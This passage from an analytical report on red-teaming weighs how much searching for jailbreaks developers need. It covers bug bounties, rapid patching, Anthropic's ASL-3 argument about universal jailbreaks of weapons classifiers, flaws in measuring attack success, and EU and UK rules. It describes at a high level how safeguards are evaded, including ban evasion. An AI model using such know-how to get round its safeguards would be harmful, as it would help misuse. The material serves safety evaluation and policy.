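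The answer depends heavily on how much the jailbreak adds to the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If it adds one in 10,000, the developer needs 60,000 hours of searching without a discovery, or about 30 people working for a year. If it adds one in 10 million, searching is worthwhile only while p is above 5%. The rule can't settle a disagreement that large, but it does identify this probability as the source.

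At some point, the developer would do better to hire specialists with different skills, or to spend the money on measures that work against undiscovered jailbreaks, such as checking who gets access to the model.

### Searching less and patching quickly

A developer can also search less before release and repair weaknesses quickly afterwards, leaving much of the searching to users and outside researchers.

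Anthropic tested how well quick repairs work on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the first half of the data, and Anthropic trained a classifier on those variations. Attacks in the second half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. On one set of biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

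Both halves came from the same exercise, so many of the later attacks probably resembled earlier ones. The test is therefore good evidence that Anthropic can quickly block variations on a known attack, but much weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. Anthropic expects some of these to take weeks or months to fix because they require a new kind of defence.

A quick repair also helps little if the developer is slow to learn of the problem. If a jailbreak circulates for 60 days before the developer notices and the repair takes three days, users are exposed for 63 days. Cutting the repair to one day reduces this to 61, while noticing the jailbreak in half the time reduces it to 33. A developer who relies on patching therefore has to keep searching after release.

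Bug bounties are one way to do that, and the developer pays only for discoveries. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons classifiers. It calculated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top reward. But most people who try earn nothing. In the public challenge, which had its own prizes, Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 for each hour the participants spent.

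Under the stopping rule, a developer should be willing to pay up to L for a jailbreak it would not otherwise have learned of. L is $1 million in the biology example, so $26,000 would be well worth paying.

Patching failures after release suits the story app, where a few children might read an unsuitable story before the fix. It is a poor substitute for searching before release when one successful attack could be catastrophic, because the attacker keeps the answers even after the developer fixes the flaw.

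### Anthropic's ASL-3 argument

In May 2025, Anthropic published its case that a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) gave enough protection against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.
2. To get them, that person would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers accurate.
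3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find.
4. If one becomes public, Anthropic will notice and repair it quickly.
5. An attacker is unlikely to have a private one, because they would have to find it well before everyone else who is looking.

Anthropic forecast that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, but wrote that it could not reliably quantify the risk of catastrophe.

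The first step rests mainly on outside experts' judgment, while the last three depend heavily on searching. The evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find comes from the invited red team and the public challenge. The test of quick repairs used red-team data, and Anthropic relies partly on its bounty to learn of new jailbreaks. The fifth step holds only while many people keep searching. If they lose interest, an attacker who finds a jailbreak could use it for longer before anyone else reports it.

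The evidence is weakest where Anthropic applies results from earlier classifiers to the smaller ones it planned to deploy. When Anthropic replayed recorded attacks, the new system blocked 98.3% and the prototype blocked 93.1%, though this comparison has the usual limits of recorded attacks. People also attacked the new classifiers before release and found several jailbreaks, but Anthropic says it had effective fixes for them.

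Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help anyone. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. A third had only internet search, a third had a model without safeguards, and a third had a protected model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the search group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

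The trial goes further than most red teaming, which, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), stops once harmful content appears and rarely compares it with what people could do using ordinary tools. But the trial had only eight people in each group and tested one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less.

The argument is also less reassuring if the first step is wrong. Anthropic will interrupt an attacker who needs months of help when it repairs the jailbreak, but an attacker who can collect a complete plan in a day only has to wait until a jailbreak is available. Anthropic considers the second case less likely but admits that it is uncertain.

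*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could quantify such an argument. Red-teamers record how many harmful requests they fulfil as they spend more time evading the safeguards. The developer adds the time it takes to get a new account after a ban, measured in a separate test, and compares the total with estimates of how long an attacker would persist.

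For example, suppose an attack takes 300 hours of work with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds 200. If 10% of would-be attackers would work for 300 hours but only 4% would work for 500, the safeguards prevent 60% of the attacks.

In this scheme, the red team keeps searching after release, and the estimated risk rises each time it finds a quicker way past the safeguards. The developer has to respond before the estimate crosses a preset limit. If the search ended, the estimate would stay the same however much attackers improved.

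### The case against relying on search

Red-team results are often less precise than they look. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. One study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it sampled 392 replies to each request with its own method and used the highest-scoring one, while sampling only one with the rival. Even if each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 replies is harmful is 98%.

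Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak and with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

Errors by the judge can also make equally safe systems look different. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each:

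| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies it wrongly calls harmful | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

A high success rate doesn't show that a model is unsafe if answering the test requests wouldn't clearly break the rules. One study used ten political requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly have broken the rules in only one case.

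Results also depend on who searches and how. Bengio and colleagues say the outcome can change significantly with the red team's makeup and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that about 6% of the random combinations of known techniques they tried on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the combinations experts assembled.

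Even the number of attempts depends on which participants are counted. In their bounty tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. This sensibly excluded people who were using the programme for something else, but it could also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered the filter.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, especially when the team had limited access or resources. Even a competent search can leave out whole groups of users. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the harms that tests miss are concentrated in languages other than English and in countries outside the West.

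Red teamers may not resemble those users either. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or related work in China. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. Judging by the interviews, subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it gives a plausible reason why more hours from the same team might not help.

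These are strong objections to using red teaming as a measurement, but they matter much less when the goal is to find flaws to fix. A jailbreak that someone else can reproduce proves that a gap exists, however many other attempts failed. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming, including for finding failures nobody had anticipated.

Filters have many of the same faults as adversarial search, because developers also measure a filter's miss rate with chosen examples and fallible judges. The objections to search therefore don't favour relying on the filter instead.

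### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. But the measures a company chooses must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, and the company must test whether they do.

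The code also requires a company to test a measure more thoroughly the more it relies on that measure, which is almost the reverse of the substitution argument. A company that calls its model safe mainly because of a filter must therefore test that filter more thoroughly than a company that uses its filter as a minor precaution.

Companies that follow the code must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and monitor their models after release. The code suggests bug bounties as one way to do this monitoring. Companies normally need outside evaluators as well, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

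A company can also ignore the code and show in some other way that it complies with the law, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It could in principle argue that its filter makes adversarial testing unnecessary, but it would still need some evidence that the filter resists attack.

Britain's guidance is voluntary and more flexible. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, collect evidence that they achieve it, and reassess them regularly as new jailbreaks appear. The evidence can include red teaming, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. A developer could follow the guidance without hiring human attackers, but installing a filter would not be enough on its own. The institute also recommends that outsiders gather or review the evidence.

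*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve AI companies had published their own safety frameworks by December 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time of the ASL-3 report required several layers of defence and, as a separate condition, red teaming that showed realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists both prompt filtering and red teaming among the measures for the second of its four risk levels.

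So the EU code, the British guidance and these two frameworks do not accept an untested filter. It is harder to establish whether companies do this testing well. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standard audits. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that outside testers use different methods from the developer's to check whether the developer's conclusions hold up.

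If a rule only required red teaming, a company could comply by spending a few hours trying old jailbreaks. The EU code makes this harder by requiring testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers the company is worried about. It also requires companies to give testers enough time, and suggests at least 20 working days for most kinds of serious risk.
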